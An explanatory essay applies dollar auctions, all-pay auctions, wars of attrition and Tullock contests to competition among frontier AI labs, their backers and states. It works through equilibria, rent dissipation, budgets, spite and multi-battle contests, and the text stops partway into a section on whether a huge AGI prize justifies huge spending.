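# Escalation traps in AI competition: dollar auctions, all-pay auctions and wars of attrition

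## The three games and how AI development is fitted to them

An escalation trap is a contest in which each further bid looks better than quitting, although the bids together leave the bidders worse off. Such traps arise where losers, like winners, cannot recover what they bid. A firm that comes second in a patent race, for example, does not get its research budget back, whereas a losing bidder for a painting keeps their money. Economists, biologists and political scientists study these contests mainly through three games: the dollar auction, the all-pay auction and the war of attrition. They have applied the games to arms races, strikes, lobbying, dying industries and fights between animals. More recently, some have applied them to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and to the states that back those companies.

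### The rules

In *The Dollar Auction game*, the economist Martin Shubik (1971) auctions a one-dollar bill. Bidding is open, each raise is five cents, and the highest bidder gets the dollar, but the losers also pay their last bids. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, note that people have run the game in two versions, one in which every bidder pays and one in which only the top two do. They prefer the first version as a model of arms and research races, because the third-placed competitor in those races has spent money too.

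Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has just bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by quitting, but only five cents by bidding $1.05 if B then quits. B can then make the same calculation, so the price climbs past the value of the dollar being auctioned. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's advice to stage the game with a large crowd at a party, "when spirits are high".

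In an all-pay auction, bidders bid without seeing one another's bids. The highest bidder wins, and everyone pays what they bid. If A bids $60 and B bids $40 for a prize worth $100, A gains $40 and B loses $40.

In a war of attrition, the rivals pay for as long as they stay in, and the last to quit wins. If each day costs each side a dollar, and A is ready to hold out for 60 days and B for 40, then B quits on day 40. A sees this and stops paying, so A ends $60 ahead and B is again $40 behind.

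So the loser pays the same amount in the last two games, but the winner does not. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, model both as sealed-bid auctions. The winner of an all-pay auction pays its own bid, while the winner of a war of attrition pays only the second-highest bid. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, attributes the difference to whether the winner hears its rival leave. In a "noisy" game it does, and can stop at once. In a "silent" game it hears nothing and continues until its planned exit, so A above would pay for all 60 days, and the war of attrition becomes an all-pay auction. Myatt also covers intermediate cases, where a player misses its rival's exit with some probability.

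The dollar auction is open, which puts it closer to the war of attrition. The winner pays its own bid, but with two bidders that is only one raise more than the loser pays. Ødegaard and Zheng point to two features that the usual war of attrition leaves out, or at least never captures together. First, bidders may not keep to their plans. A bidder may decide beforehand to stop at 50 cents, but on reaching 50 cents finds that the money is already committed and that one more small raise would retake the lead. Second, a bidder who sits out a round can come back. With three or more players, the lowest bidder can let the leaders wear each other down and then outbid both.

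### Equilibrium, sunk cost and rent dissipation

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It need not be good for anyone. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed bids, and the all-pay auction for $100 is the standard example, because at least one player can always do better by changing its bid. If A knew that B would bid $40, A would bid $41. But then B would do better by bidding $42 or nothing, and if B bid nothing, A would have bid $40 more than it needed to. In equilibrium, each player instead uses a mixed strategy, picking its bid at random with set probabilities so that the rival can't predict it.

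A sunk cost is a cost already paid that no later choice can recover, such as the 95 cents in the dollar auction. Bidder A can have good reason to keep bidding even if it ignores that money. Going from 95 cents to $1.05 costs ten cents more and gives A a chance at a dollar, so the raise is worthwhile whenever B is more than 10% likely to quit. Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a failing course *because of* what has already gone in. In both cases an observer sees a bidder raise when it is behind, which is much of why real contests are hard to interpret.

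Rent dissipation is the total cost of competing for a prize divided by the prize's value (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022, *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*). Economists call a prize of this sort a rent and the effort to win it rent seeking. In the all-pay example, A and B together spent $100 on a $100 prize, which is full dissipation; in the war of attrition they spent $80, or 80%. In the *Search Contests* (2026) model, players pay for each attempt at finding something good, and the best find wins. When the number of attempts is unlimited, their total spending equals the value of the prize and each player's expected gain is exactly zero.

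### Three meanings of overbidding

People who say that AI companies are overbidding may mean that the companies are spending more than the prize is worth, bidding more than they would in equilibrium, or racing faster than they would jointly choose. One of these can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, bidders do not on average spend more in total than the prize is worth. But their bids are random and sometimes all come out high together. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (Baye, Kovenock and De Vries) shows that total spending exceeds the prize's value in half of all plays with two bidders, and still in 44% as the number of bidders grows without limit. An observer of one such contest would see waste even though every bidder had followed the equilibrium strategy. *The AGI Race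 and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a stranger case, in which firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race in equilibrium even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, so any bid exceeds what the prize is worth.

Whether a bid in the dollar auction is above equilibrium depends on which equilibrium is meant. Ødegaard and Zheng find one in which someone bids a nickel and nobody answers. A player who answers with a dime has bid above that prediction, even though the two bids total only 15 cents for a dollar prize. The same auction also has a range of other equilibria, with expected total payments from a nickel to the full dollar.

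The third meaning compares what the rivals do with what they would do if they could decide together. Two bidders who stop at 30 and 35 cents have spent less than a dollar between them and may have played an equilibrium throughout, but if they had decided together, they would have stopped at the first nickel. The clearest illustration for AI is Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Gan sets the model's parameters so that the racing labs are exactly at equilibrium. The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates, so the two figures illustrate this kind of overbidding but are little guide to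 its actual size. The joint payoff also covers only the labs' own stakes, and customers and bystanders might want a different speed.

### Bidders, bids, prize and exit in AI

The labs are the obvious bidders, but they bid largely with other people's money, which makes their backers bidders too. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) describes the cost of the race pushing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI towards public stock markets, where shareholders would also become bidders. The large technology companies that own the data centres are bidders as well. In *The Gonzo Size of the HyperScaler DataCenter Investment Boom*, the economist Brad DeLong writes that their spending "looks more like a dollar auction". States are also bidders. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, compared international conflict to the auction because governments in conflict commit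 resources they will not get back, but he also listed differences between the two. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, suggest that their model of two AI firms may also apply to the United States and China.

The bids are mainly money, computing power and staff. Formal models are narrower. In Gan's, a lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, and chips used that way cannot serve customers or safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out spending. Its two firms advance at a constant speed until they stop, and staying in raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. That risk is a bid only in a loose sense, but it plays the same role in the model.

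It also matters where the bids go, because bidders can be caught in an escalation trap whether or not everybody else gains. In Shubik's auction, the auctioneer keeps the bids. Ødegaard and Zheng mention the Netflix Prize, which offered a million dollars for a better film-recommendation algorithm and let the organiser benefit from the work of every entrant, including the losers. DeLong similarly thinks the AI build-out may be very good for users and bad for the companies paying for it.

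The prize is whatever the winner gains over the loser. For labs that is commercial leadership, and for states it is strategic leadership. Both are less clearly defined than the dollar in a dollar auction. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that AI is clearly an arms race, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. If she is right, the rivals may be not so much trapped as mistaken about the value of what they are bidding for.

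Exit means an irreversible, or at least costly, decision to stop competing for the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has stopped can never restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has. A lab could do something similar by giving up on new frontier models and continuing to sell its old ones. Pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible, is not exit because the lab is still competing. A pause that a lab can lift next quarter is more like sitting out a round of the dollar auction than leaving the auction.

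### What the comparison assumes

Four conditions have to hold, at least roughly, for the games to carry over.

- The bid is lost. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, describes adversaries who commit resources irreversibly. A training run that produces a beaten model may fit that description. A data centre that its owner can rent to someone else fits it only in part, and the part that the owner recovers is an investment and not a bid.
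- The loser gets little. In the dollar auction the runner-up gets nothing. *Search Contests*, which takes AI labs tuning their models as one of its motivating cases, concedes that in reality more than one firm can profit, and sets this aside to keep the model simple.
- The prize does not depend on the bids. A dollar stays a dollar however high the bidding goes. What a lab earns depends on how good its model is, as *Search Contests* also grants, so heavier bidding may enlarge the prize. Or it may destroy it: in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to win.
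- Rivals can see each other. Labs' internal models run ahead of their public ones, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) builds this in as a lag before rivals can observe a new capability. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead that a firm can build in secret, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to go slowly.

The last condition determines whether the comparison works and helps determine which game fits. For Myatt, a winner who never learns of the rival's exit is in an all-pay auction. Fudenberg and Koh get a war of attrition when news of a stop arrives late, because each firm would then like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

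### How a trap differs from a prisoner's dilemma

The most common alternative description of the AI race is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by one action whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had refrained. DeLong quotes the accounting scholar Christian Leuz, who told the Financial Times that the data-centre build-out is "essentially a prisoner's dilemma", but DeLong himself chooses the dollar auction. A player in a prisoner's dilemma does better to carry on even if the rival stops, whereas a bidder in an escalation trap has no reason to raise again once the rival has quit. It therefore matters in an escalation trap when each player stops and whether the other has already stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's model contains both situations. While the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm wants to keep going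 regardless of its rival; once the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops too. A dollar auction also lets players stay out at no cost, an option the prisoner's dilemma lacks, and staying out is often the best move once somebody else has opened the bidding. O'Neill concludes from this that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, is "not innately a trap", because rational players would never bid against each other and a bidding war therefore needs some irrationality to start. Ødegaard and Zheng disagree that irrationality is needed. They argue that the game has so many equilibria that perfectly rational bidders could escalate simply because they failed to coordinate on the same one.

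## The dollar auction: how bidding escalates and what rational bidders would do

Much of O'Neill's disagreement with Ødegaard and Zheng arises because they analyze different auctions. O'Neill gives both bidders a fixed budget that they both know, while Ødegaard and Zheng, like Shubik, set no limit. Other models change another rule, such as how much a bidder may raise at once, which often changes the answer.

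### How the bidding passes a dollar

The paradox arises if bidders look only one raise ahead. The trailing bidder is a nickel below the leading bid and has to go a nickel above it, so retaking the lead always costs ten cents.

| Trailing bid | Leading bid | Result of quitting | Result of one raise, if the rival then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | lose $0.05 | gain $0.85 |
| $0.20 | $0.25 | lose $0.20 | gain $0.70 |
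| $0.50 | $0.55 | lose $0.50 | gain $0.40 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | lose $0.95 | lose $0.05 |
| $1.50 | $1.55 | lose $1.50 | lose $0.60 |

In every row, raising comes out 90 cents better than quitting, so a bidder who raises at five cents for that reason has the same reason to raise at $1.50. Once the bids reach 50 and 55 cents, they total more than a dollar, and the auctioneer profits whoever wins. Above a dollar, the winner loses money too, but neither fact changes a bidder's next decision. Conversable Economist quotes Shubik's remark that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon", or roughly $1.50 to $2.50 from each of the two paying bidders.

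The condition in the last column is the weak point, because a raise pays only if the rival is likely enough to quit, and that likelihood depends on what the rival expects to happen at higher bids.

### Known budgets

O'Neill made the problem solvable by limiting what the bidders could spend. He also ruled out threats and deals, and assumed that a bidder stays put when bidding and not bidding would leave it equally well off. Raises can be any whole number of nickels. If both budgets are *b* nickels and the prize is worth *s* nickels, the first bidder should open at

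(*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1) + 1

nickels, where "mod" means the remainder after division, and the other should stay out. In his example both bidders have $2.50, so *b* is 50 and *s* is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding one gives 12 nickels, or 60 cents.

The proof works backwards from the budget. A bid of $2.50 wins because nobody can top it. A bidder will pay up to 95 cents more to make that bid, since it gets a dollar in return. So a bidder who has reached $1.55 will go to $2.50 if challenged, and a rival who is still below $1.55 can't profitably get there first. The rival quits, so a bid of $1.55 also wins. By the same reasoning, a bidder at 60 cents will pay 95 cents more to reach $1.55, so a bid of 60 cents wins too. The opener can start at 60 cents. Its rival, who has bid nothing, would have to spend $1.55 to reach the next safe point, which is more than the dollar prize.

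Opening below 60 cents doesn't work. If the opener bids a nickel, the rival bids 60 cents, and the opener would then have to spend too much to reach $1.55. If both play correctly, the auction ends after a single bid of 60 cents, which gains the opener 40 cents and leaves the rival with no gain or loss.

A small change in the bidders' budgets can greatly change the right opening bid. Each extra nickel in both budgets raises it by a nickel, until it reaches 95 cents at budgets of $2.85. At $2.90 it falls to five cents. An opener who believes that both sides have $2.90 when they actually have $2.85 will bid a nickel, and a better-informed rival will answer with 95 cents and take the dollar.

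Unequal budgets matter even more. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues, 2015) restates O'Neill's result for that case: a richer opener bids a single unit, a poorer one bids *s* − 1, and the rival passes either way. Against a rival with $2.50, an opener with $2.50 should bid 60 cents, an opener with $2.55 should bid five cents, and an opener with $2.45 should bid 95 cents. The richer opener can always top the rival's final bid, so five cents is enough to deter the rival. The poorer opener must bid so high that topping the bid would cost the rival the full dollar.

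A nickel is 2% of these budgets. Frontier labs don't know one another's budgets that precisely, and a lab can raise more money from its investors during the contest, so the formula doesn't help much in deciding what a lab should bid. The backward reasoning is more useful because it shows that two bidders have no reason to start a fight if they can both see where it would end and agree on where that is.

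### Draws and shows of strength

Leininger re-examined the auction with fixed bid increments and found new strategies that still confirmed O'Neill's conclusion. He found escalation in a more general version. According to Ødegaard and Zheng, one of his variants removes the minimum raise, so the bidders can keep topping each other while the price rises more and more slowly and then levels off. In his escalating equilibria, both sides hold firm at first, then become conciliatory and settle at a common level of commitment, an outcome he calls a "draw".

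Demange (1992) proved in *Rational Escalation* that when bidders are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. A raise gives the rival no new information when both budgets are known, but when they are not, bidders can use raises to show which of them is stronger. A strong bidder may have to spend quite a lot to convince a doubtful rival. Ødegaard and Zheng describe the escalation in her model as moderate, because she keeps O'Neill's limit on what the bidders can spend.

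This explanation differs from Shubik's. If rivals are escalating to show their strength, credible information about their resources might end the contest early. Such information would not help bidders who already know everything about each other and are escalating anyway.

### No budget limit

Without budget limits, O'Neill's backward reasoning has no starting point. *Surplus dissipating equilibria in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2019) solves this version for bidders who know the prize's value, *v*, and raise by a fixed amount, *d*. In the equilibrium where two bidders bid against each other, whoever is behind raises with probability 1 − 2*d*/*v* and otherwise quits. For a one-dollar prize and five-cent raises, the probability of raising is 90%.

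Suppose B is behind and can raise its bid for ten cents. If B raises, A is then behind and quits with probability 10%, and a 10% chance of a dollar is worth ten cents. If A raises instead, B is behind again, and being behind is worth nothing. Raising is therefore worth exactly what it costs, so B is indifferent between raising and quitting and is willing to choose at random. The same is true at every price. The money B has already spent doesn't affect the calculation.

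From a price of ten cents, it takes 19 raises in a row to pass a dollar, which has a probability of 0.9 to the 19th power, or about 13.5%. So in roughly one fight in seven, the winner pays more than a dollar for a dollar, even though neither bidder has made a mistake. The two bids together exceed a dollar after only nine raises, which happens 39% of the time.

However, expected total payments never exceed the prize, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. The working paper by Ødegaard and Zheng shows that with two bidders, the expected total is a nickel plus *x* times a dollar, where *x* is the probability that anyone answers the opening bid. Any *x* from zero to 95% gives an equilibrium. The answering bid costs ten cents and buys a lead worth ten cents, so the second bidder is indifferent between answering and staying out. The opening nickel is worth bidding as long as it has at least a 5% chance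 of going unanswered. Once somebody has answered, the expected total is $1.05, made up of 15 cents already bid and 90 cents still to come, but the auctions that stop at a nickel lower the overall average.

The bidders can't tell from the rules which of these equilibria they are in, and Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the resulting failures to coordinate might explain the overbidding in laboratory dollar auctions.

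An auction without limits also has two much simpler equilibria. In one, Alice always raises and Bob always quits; in the other, they swap roles. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) adds that there is no equilibrium in which neither player ever bids, because either could then take the prize for the minimum bid. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, a 2011 paper on the same auction, argues that both players can rationally keep bidding if each expects the other to quit. Alice acts on the equilibrium in which Bob quits, and Bob acts on the one in which Alice quits, so their expectations cannot both be right.

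This is a rather weak standard of rationality, because after fifteen raises the belief that the rival always quits has been wrong seven or eight times, and most people would want a bidder to learn from that. Random quitting avoids this problem, since a rival who raises nine times out of ten will often produce a long run. But it doesn't fit Shubik's parties well. For the two bidders to pay three dollars or more between them, the price has to rise 29 times after ten cents, which happens in under 5% of fights. If totals of that size really were common, some of his guests were probably not following this strategy.

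### A third bidder

A bidder in a dollar auction can sit out and come back only if there are at least three bidders, because with two, whoever fails to answer a raise loses immediately. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, find equilibria in which all three bidders stay in the contest by sitting out at times and coming back.

Suppose A leads, B is second and C is third. C keeps trying to retake the lead until it falls a certain distance behind, then gives up for good. When C is one raise short of that distance, B stops bidding and leaves the decision to C. If C takes the lead, the three-way bidding starts again; otherwise the auction ends and A wins.

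B lets C overtake it because waiting is worth slightly more to B than raising. A raise would cost B ten cents and, if it went through, push C out. B would then lead a two-way contest, but that lead would be worth only the ten cents B had just paid. If B waits and C jumps ahead, B falls to third place, which is still worth a little in this contest.

Such equilibria exist when the prize is large relative to the raise. The simplest kind needs a prize of more than 17.5 raises, so a dollar auctioned in five-cent raises qualifies, at 20 raises. C then gives up when it is 20 cents behind, and B pauses when C is 15 cents behind. Solving the equations for this case shows that C jumps from 15 cents behind about 22% of the time. When the three bids are five cents apart, A's position is worth 20 cents, B's about 39 cents and C's 2.5 cents. B's position is worth more than A's because B's next raise can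 put it in the lead with C 15 cents behind, and from there it wins immediately nearly four times in five.

Together the three positions are worth about 62 cents, compared with ten cents in a two-way fight at the same stage. So once a fight has begun, the leaders may do better to keep a third rival in it than to drive it out, though this doesn't make starting a fight a good idea.

### Jump bids and deeper purses

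A bidder may also be able to raise by much more than the minimum. In *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006) compare auctions with and without such jumps, and with and without budget limits. In their model, bidders take turns and may value the prize differently, but each knows the other's valuation. They acknowledge that Leininger had published very similar results in 1991.

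With minimum raises and no budget limit, there is an equilibrium in which both bidders quit at random and the one who values the prize more is more likely to lose. Each bidder quits just often enough to make the other indifferent about continuing. If A values the prize at $2 and B values it at $1, B quits only half as often as A, because A is willing to continue for a smaller chance of winning.

Jump bids reverse this. A could raise by $1.50 in a single bid, and B would quit because catching up would require spending more than a dollar. In equilibrium, A never has to make the jump, because B knows A could and quits at the first opportunity. A then gets the prize for the minimum bid or less.

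Budget limits bring back the possibility that the bidder who values the prize less wins it. If only minimum raises are possible, the bidder with the larger budget wins whatever the two valuations are. Just before the poorer bidder ran out of money, the richer one would certainly carry on, so the poorer one would quit. The same reasoning applies at each earlier bid, back to the start of the auction, even if both budgets are many times the value of the prize. In a sealed-bid all-pay auction, any budget beyond the bidder's valuation makes no difference, because nobody would plan to bid that much. It matters in an open auction because earlier bids are sunk, and a bidder may end up committing more in total than the prize is worth.

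When bidders have limited budgets and can raise by more than the minimum, each has a ceiling, which is the smaller of its budget and its valuation. Usually the bidder with the higher ceiling wins, but Dekel and colleagues give an example where the bidder with the larger budget wins instead. A values the prize at $10.50 and has $20. B values it at $13.50 and has $15. Bids are in whole dollars and A goes first. Suppose A opens at $6. B would bid at most $13, because the prize is worth only $13.50 to it. A would then raise its own bid by $10 to $16, since the prize is worth $10.50 to it, and B couldn't match that with its $15. B can foresee this, so it never bids. A could open somewhat lower than $6 and still win. But if B went first, it could open at $11, and A would quit.

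All this assumes that valuations are public. When they are private, a large opening bid can also reveal how much the bidder values the prize. Dekel and colleagues describe an equilibrium, for bidders without budget limits, in which the opening bid rises with the opener's valuation. Suppose that A values the prize at 80 cents and B's valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to a dollar. A opens at 32 cents, and B can infer from this that A's valuation is 80 cents. B quits if its valuation is lower, and if it is higher, B bids 80 cents and A quits, so there are never more than two bids. Dekel and colleagues do not show that this is the only equilibrium. Together with Demange's result, it suggests that private information can lead to either a long contest or a very short one, depending on the other rules.

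### Spite

In all of these models the bidders care only about their own money. Waniek and colleagues study what happens when one bidder also wants the other to lose money. A spiteful bidder's payoff is (1 − α) times its own profit minus α times its rival's, where α is between zero and one. An ordinary bidder has α = 0, while a bidder with α = 1, whom they call malicious, cares only about making the rival lose as much as possible.

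O'Neill's strategy is safe only against a rival who also wants to make money. Suppose an ordinary bidder follows it without suspecting that the other bidder is malicious, and each has $2.50. The ordinary bidder opens at 60 cents and expects to win, but the malicious one bids 65. By O'Neill's reasoning the ordinary bidder is still in a winning position, so it raises its bid by 95 cents to $1.55, where no sensible rival would continue. The malicious bidder then bids $2.50. The ordinary bidder loses $1.55, and the malicious bidder is content to have paid $2.50 for a dollar.

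A malicious bidder can do more damage when its budget is smaller than its victim's. A victim with the smaller budget opens at 95 cents, quits as soon as it is outbid, and loses the 95 cents. A victim with the larger budget keeps bidding because it knows it can win in the end. If the malicious bidder has $2.00 and the victim has $2.50, the malicious bidder can make the victim pay $2.05 for the dollar, a loss of $1.05.

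Much of this depends on the victim not knowing that the other bidder is spiteful. A later paper, *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017), covers the case where each bidder knows how spiteful the other is. If both have a spite coefficient of one half or more, they still bid against each other, and with budgets of $2.50 each, their final bids are $2.50 and $1.50. If only one is that spiteful, the other usually doesn't bid, and the spiteful bidder wins the dollar for a nickel.

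A rival's losses can be useful to companies and governments, even though they may not feel spite. Waniek and colleagues cite Saudi Arabia's high oil production, which they describe as aimed at hurting its main competitors. A firm that expects to face the same rival again has a similar reason to count the rival's losses as a gain. When both bidders are only mildly spiteful, the auction usually stops after one bid, much as in O'Neill's solution. Sometimes, though, an opening bid would have to equal or exceed the prize's value to deter the other bidder, and any lower bid would start a bidding war, so neither bids and the dollar goes unsold.

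## All-pay auctions: how much of the prize is spent in total

Expected spending in Ødegaard and Zheng's dollar auction can be anywhere from a nickel to a dollar, depending on the equilibrium. It is more definite in an all-pay auction, because bids are sealed and nobody can scare off a rival with an early raise.

### Two equal bidders

Suppose A and B each value a prize at $100 and both know this. In equilibrium, each picks a bid at random between zero and $100, with every amount equally likely. If B bids this way, a bid of $30 gives A a 30% chance of winning, which is worth $30. Any other bid up to $100 is also worth what it costs, so A expects to break even whichever amount it bids and is willing to pick at random too.

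The average bid is $50, so the two bidders together spend $100 on average, the full value of the prize. The total is equally likely to be above or below that average, so two bidders spend more than the prize half the time, as Baye and colleagues find. The total exceeds $150 one time in eight.

The winner usually does well. The higher of two such bids averages about $67 and the lower about $33, so on average the winner gains $33 and the loser loses $33. If five bidders all use the same equilibrium strategy, each bids $20 on average and the total still averages $100. The winner's bid averages about $56, so the winner gains about $44 on average and the other four lose about $11 each. Looking only at the winner's results would therefore make bidding seem very profitable.

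### A clear favourite

Now suppose that A values the prize at $100 and B at only $60. B won't bid more than $60, so A has no reason to either. In equilibrium, A picks a bid at random between zero and $60. B stays out 40% of the time, and otherwise picks from the same range as A. On average A bids $30 and B bids $18, for a total of $48. For any two values *v*₁ and *v*₂, where *v*₁ is the larger, the expected total is

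*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂) / (2*v*₁).

If both had valued the prize at $60, they would have spent $60 in total, so raising A's valuation by $40 lowers total spending by $12. A bids as it did before, and the whole drop comes from B, which now often bids nothing. As A's valuation rises further, B bids less often and the total falls towards $30.

A expects to gain $40, the gap between the two valuations, and B expects to gain nothing. *Search Contests* gives a more general version of this result, due to Siegel, in which competition reduces a winner's profit to its advantage over the strongest rival it keeps out. Identical bidders have no advantage, so they earn nothing.

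A cost advantage works in much the same way, and may be more relevant to AI labs, which pay different prices for computing power. Suppose A and B both value the prize at $100, but B pays $5 for computing power that costs A $3. A again expects to gain $40 and B nothing. Each spends $30 on average, so together they spend 60% of the prize's value.

### When a higher bid only improves the odds

The lab that spends the most on training doesn't always get the best model, and the economist Gordon Tullock's contest allows for this. In its simplest form, a bidder's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a bid of $60 against $40 wins 60% of the time.

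Suppose bidders compete for a $100 prize, and each bidder's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. Two equal bidders then bid $25 each. Another dollar would raise a bidder's chance from 50% to just under 51%, which is worth about 98 cents, so neither spends it. Together they spend $50, and each expects to gain $25. In general, *n* equal bidders spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, or $75 if there are four of them and $90 if there are ten. In an all-pay auction, where the highest bidder always wins, two equal bidders are enough to bring total spending up to the full value of the prize, on average.

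| Value to A and B | Expected total, all-pay auction | Total, simplest Tullock contest |
|---|---|---|
| $100 and $100 | $100 | $50 |
| $60 and $60 | $60 | $30 |
| $100 and $60 | $48 | $37.50 |

Making A the favourite by raising its valuation from $60 to $100 lowers total spending in the all-pay auction but raises it in the Tullock contest. B has some chance of winning a Tullock contest however much A bids, so it still spends $14, only $1 less than before, while A spends more. Whether a clear leader in AI would reduce total spending therefore depends partly on how reliably the biggest spender gets the best model.

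Tullock also considered contests in which extra spending improves the odds of winning more sharply. If spending twice as much as a rival gives odds of four to one, two equal bidders spend the entire prize between them. If it gives odds of eight to one, the same calculation implies systematic overspending, with $150 spent between them on a $100 prize. This isn't an equilibrium, because each bidder would expect to lose $25 and could avoid that loss by staying out. Baye and colleagues therefore call the original analysis flawed.

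In practice, people who compete for political favours seem to spend far less than the favours are worth, a puzzle known as the "Tullock paradox". Dickson lists several explanations that economists have offered, including risk aversion, unequal valuations and uncertainty about the number of rivals. At least the last two probably apply to AI as well.

### Leads that last and leads that don't

AI labs compete over one generation of models after another. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests of this sort, in which two players spend resources on each battle in a series and compete for a single prize awarded at the end.

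In a best-of-three contest for $100, where each battle is a Tullock contest in its simplest form, each player spends about $16 on the first battle. The loser then has to win twice in a row, so it spends only about $5 on the second battle, while the leader spends about $14 and wins three times in four. If the trailing player wins the second battle, they each spend $25 on the decider. The expected total is $64, which is more than the $50 they would spend on a single battle but well short of the prize. A player who falls behind sees little point in spending, so the leader doesn't need to spend much either. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

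Making the contest longer doesn't remove the effect. In a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. Deng and colleagues prove that total spending stays below the prize by at least a fixed proportion, however large the required lead. A player far enough ahead is almost certain to win, even if the finish is a long way off. In both the tug-of-war and the best-of-three, an early win counts as much as a later one.

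If the prize instead goes to the first player to win, say, ten battles in a row, a single defeat wipes out the lead, so the trailing player keeps trying. As the required run gets longer, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

Deng and colleagues find that spending comes close to the full prize if and only if both players will almost certainly, at some point, be in a position worth almost nothing. Suppose, for example, there is a 99% chance that both players will at some point be in a position worth no more than 1% of the prize. A player can't recover what it spent before that point, so at the start it can expect to gain at most about 2% of the prize. The two players' bids must therefore total at least 96% of the prize on average.

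Deng and colleagues model technological competition between an incumbent and a challenger. In each round there is some chance of a shock, such as a new invention, that forces the incumbent to defend its position. The incumbent has a large advantage in these fights. For example, it might need to win only one battle, while the challenger has to win several in a row. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round gets the prize. The challenger will probably lose any one fight, but over enough rounds the incumbency will almost certainly change hands, and total spending approaches the full prize. Deng and colleagues mention Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as leaders whose advantages stopped mattering when the technology changed.

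If AI leadership keeps changing hands in this way, the labs could together spend nearly the full value of the prize, even if one of them looks comfortably ahead at any moment. However, the model awards the prize only at the end. If a lab earns money each time it leads, it keeps that money when it falls behind, and the argument that the labs would spend nearly the whole prize no longer holds. The proofs also cover only two players, although Deng and colleagues conjecture that the main ideas extend to more.

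Followers may also catch up without overtaking the leader. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes open-source models consistently closing the gap to the frontier within months. This shortens a lead, but if copying is cheap it also makes the lead less valuable, and rivals bid less for a smaller prize. Leads could instead last longer, for example if the best model helps its owner build the next one faster. The race would then look more like a tug-of-war, with heavy spending while the rivals are level and much less once one of them is clearly ahead.

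### A race to AGI that few teams enter

Naudé, Gries and Dimitri argue that winner-takes-all rewards give large firms a strong reason to invest in AGI research, and they model the resulting arms race as an innovation contest. In a simple all-pay model, such a race could end up with very few entrants.

Two teams invest *x*₁ and *x*₂, and team 1 wins with probability

*a*₁*x*₁ / (*b* + *x*₁ + *x*₂).

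Here *a*₁ is the best chance that team 1's technology could give it, and *b* measures how hard AGI is to build. Because *b* is above zero, a team may fail even if it has no rival. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, not its profit, but won't invest so much that it expects to lose money.

Suppose that AGI is worth $100, *b* is $10, and the best possible chance of building it is 50% for team 1 and 40% for team 2. Team 1 can break even as long as the two teams' combined investment is no more than $40 (50% of $100, minus $10). Team 2's limit is $30. So team 1 invests $40, which gives it a 40% chance, and expects to break even. Team 2's first dollar would then buy a chance worth only 78 cents, so it stays out. If there are more teams, only the one with the highest limit enters, unless several tie for the highest.

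This depends heavily on what the teams want. If team 1 maximises profit while team 2 still maximises its chance of winning, team 1 invests only $8 and team 2 enters with $22, which makes the weaker team more than twice as likely to win as team 1. If both maximise profit, both enter and invest about $20 in total, half of what team 1 spent alone. In this example, the field is small because the strongest team is willing to give up all its profit to win, and not simply because AGI is hard. That might describe a lab whose founders care mainly about being first, but it fits a company run for its shareholders less well.

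An intermediate prize makes the teams invest more. Suppose a team that fails to build AGI may still produce a lesser system worth $20, and team 1 has at most a 50% chance of doing so. Team 1 now invests $50, and its chance of building AGI rises from 40% to about 42%. Labs already sell lesser systems, and the prospect of those sales makes a large bid for AGI less risky.

### Does a huge prize justify huge spending?

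One common defence of AI spending is that if the first company to build AGI could earn trillions, spending hundreds of billions to be first is rational. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, suggests in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that a belief that only a few companies with superior technology will dominate may be partly driving the race. It expects the five largest data-centre operators to spend over a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026.

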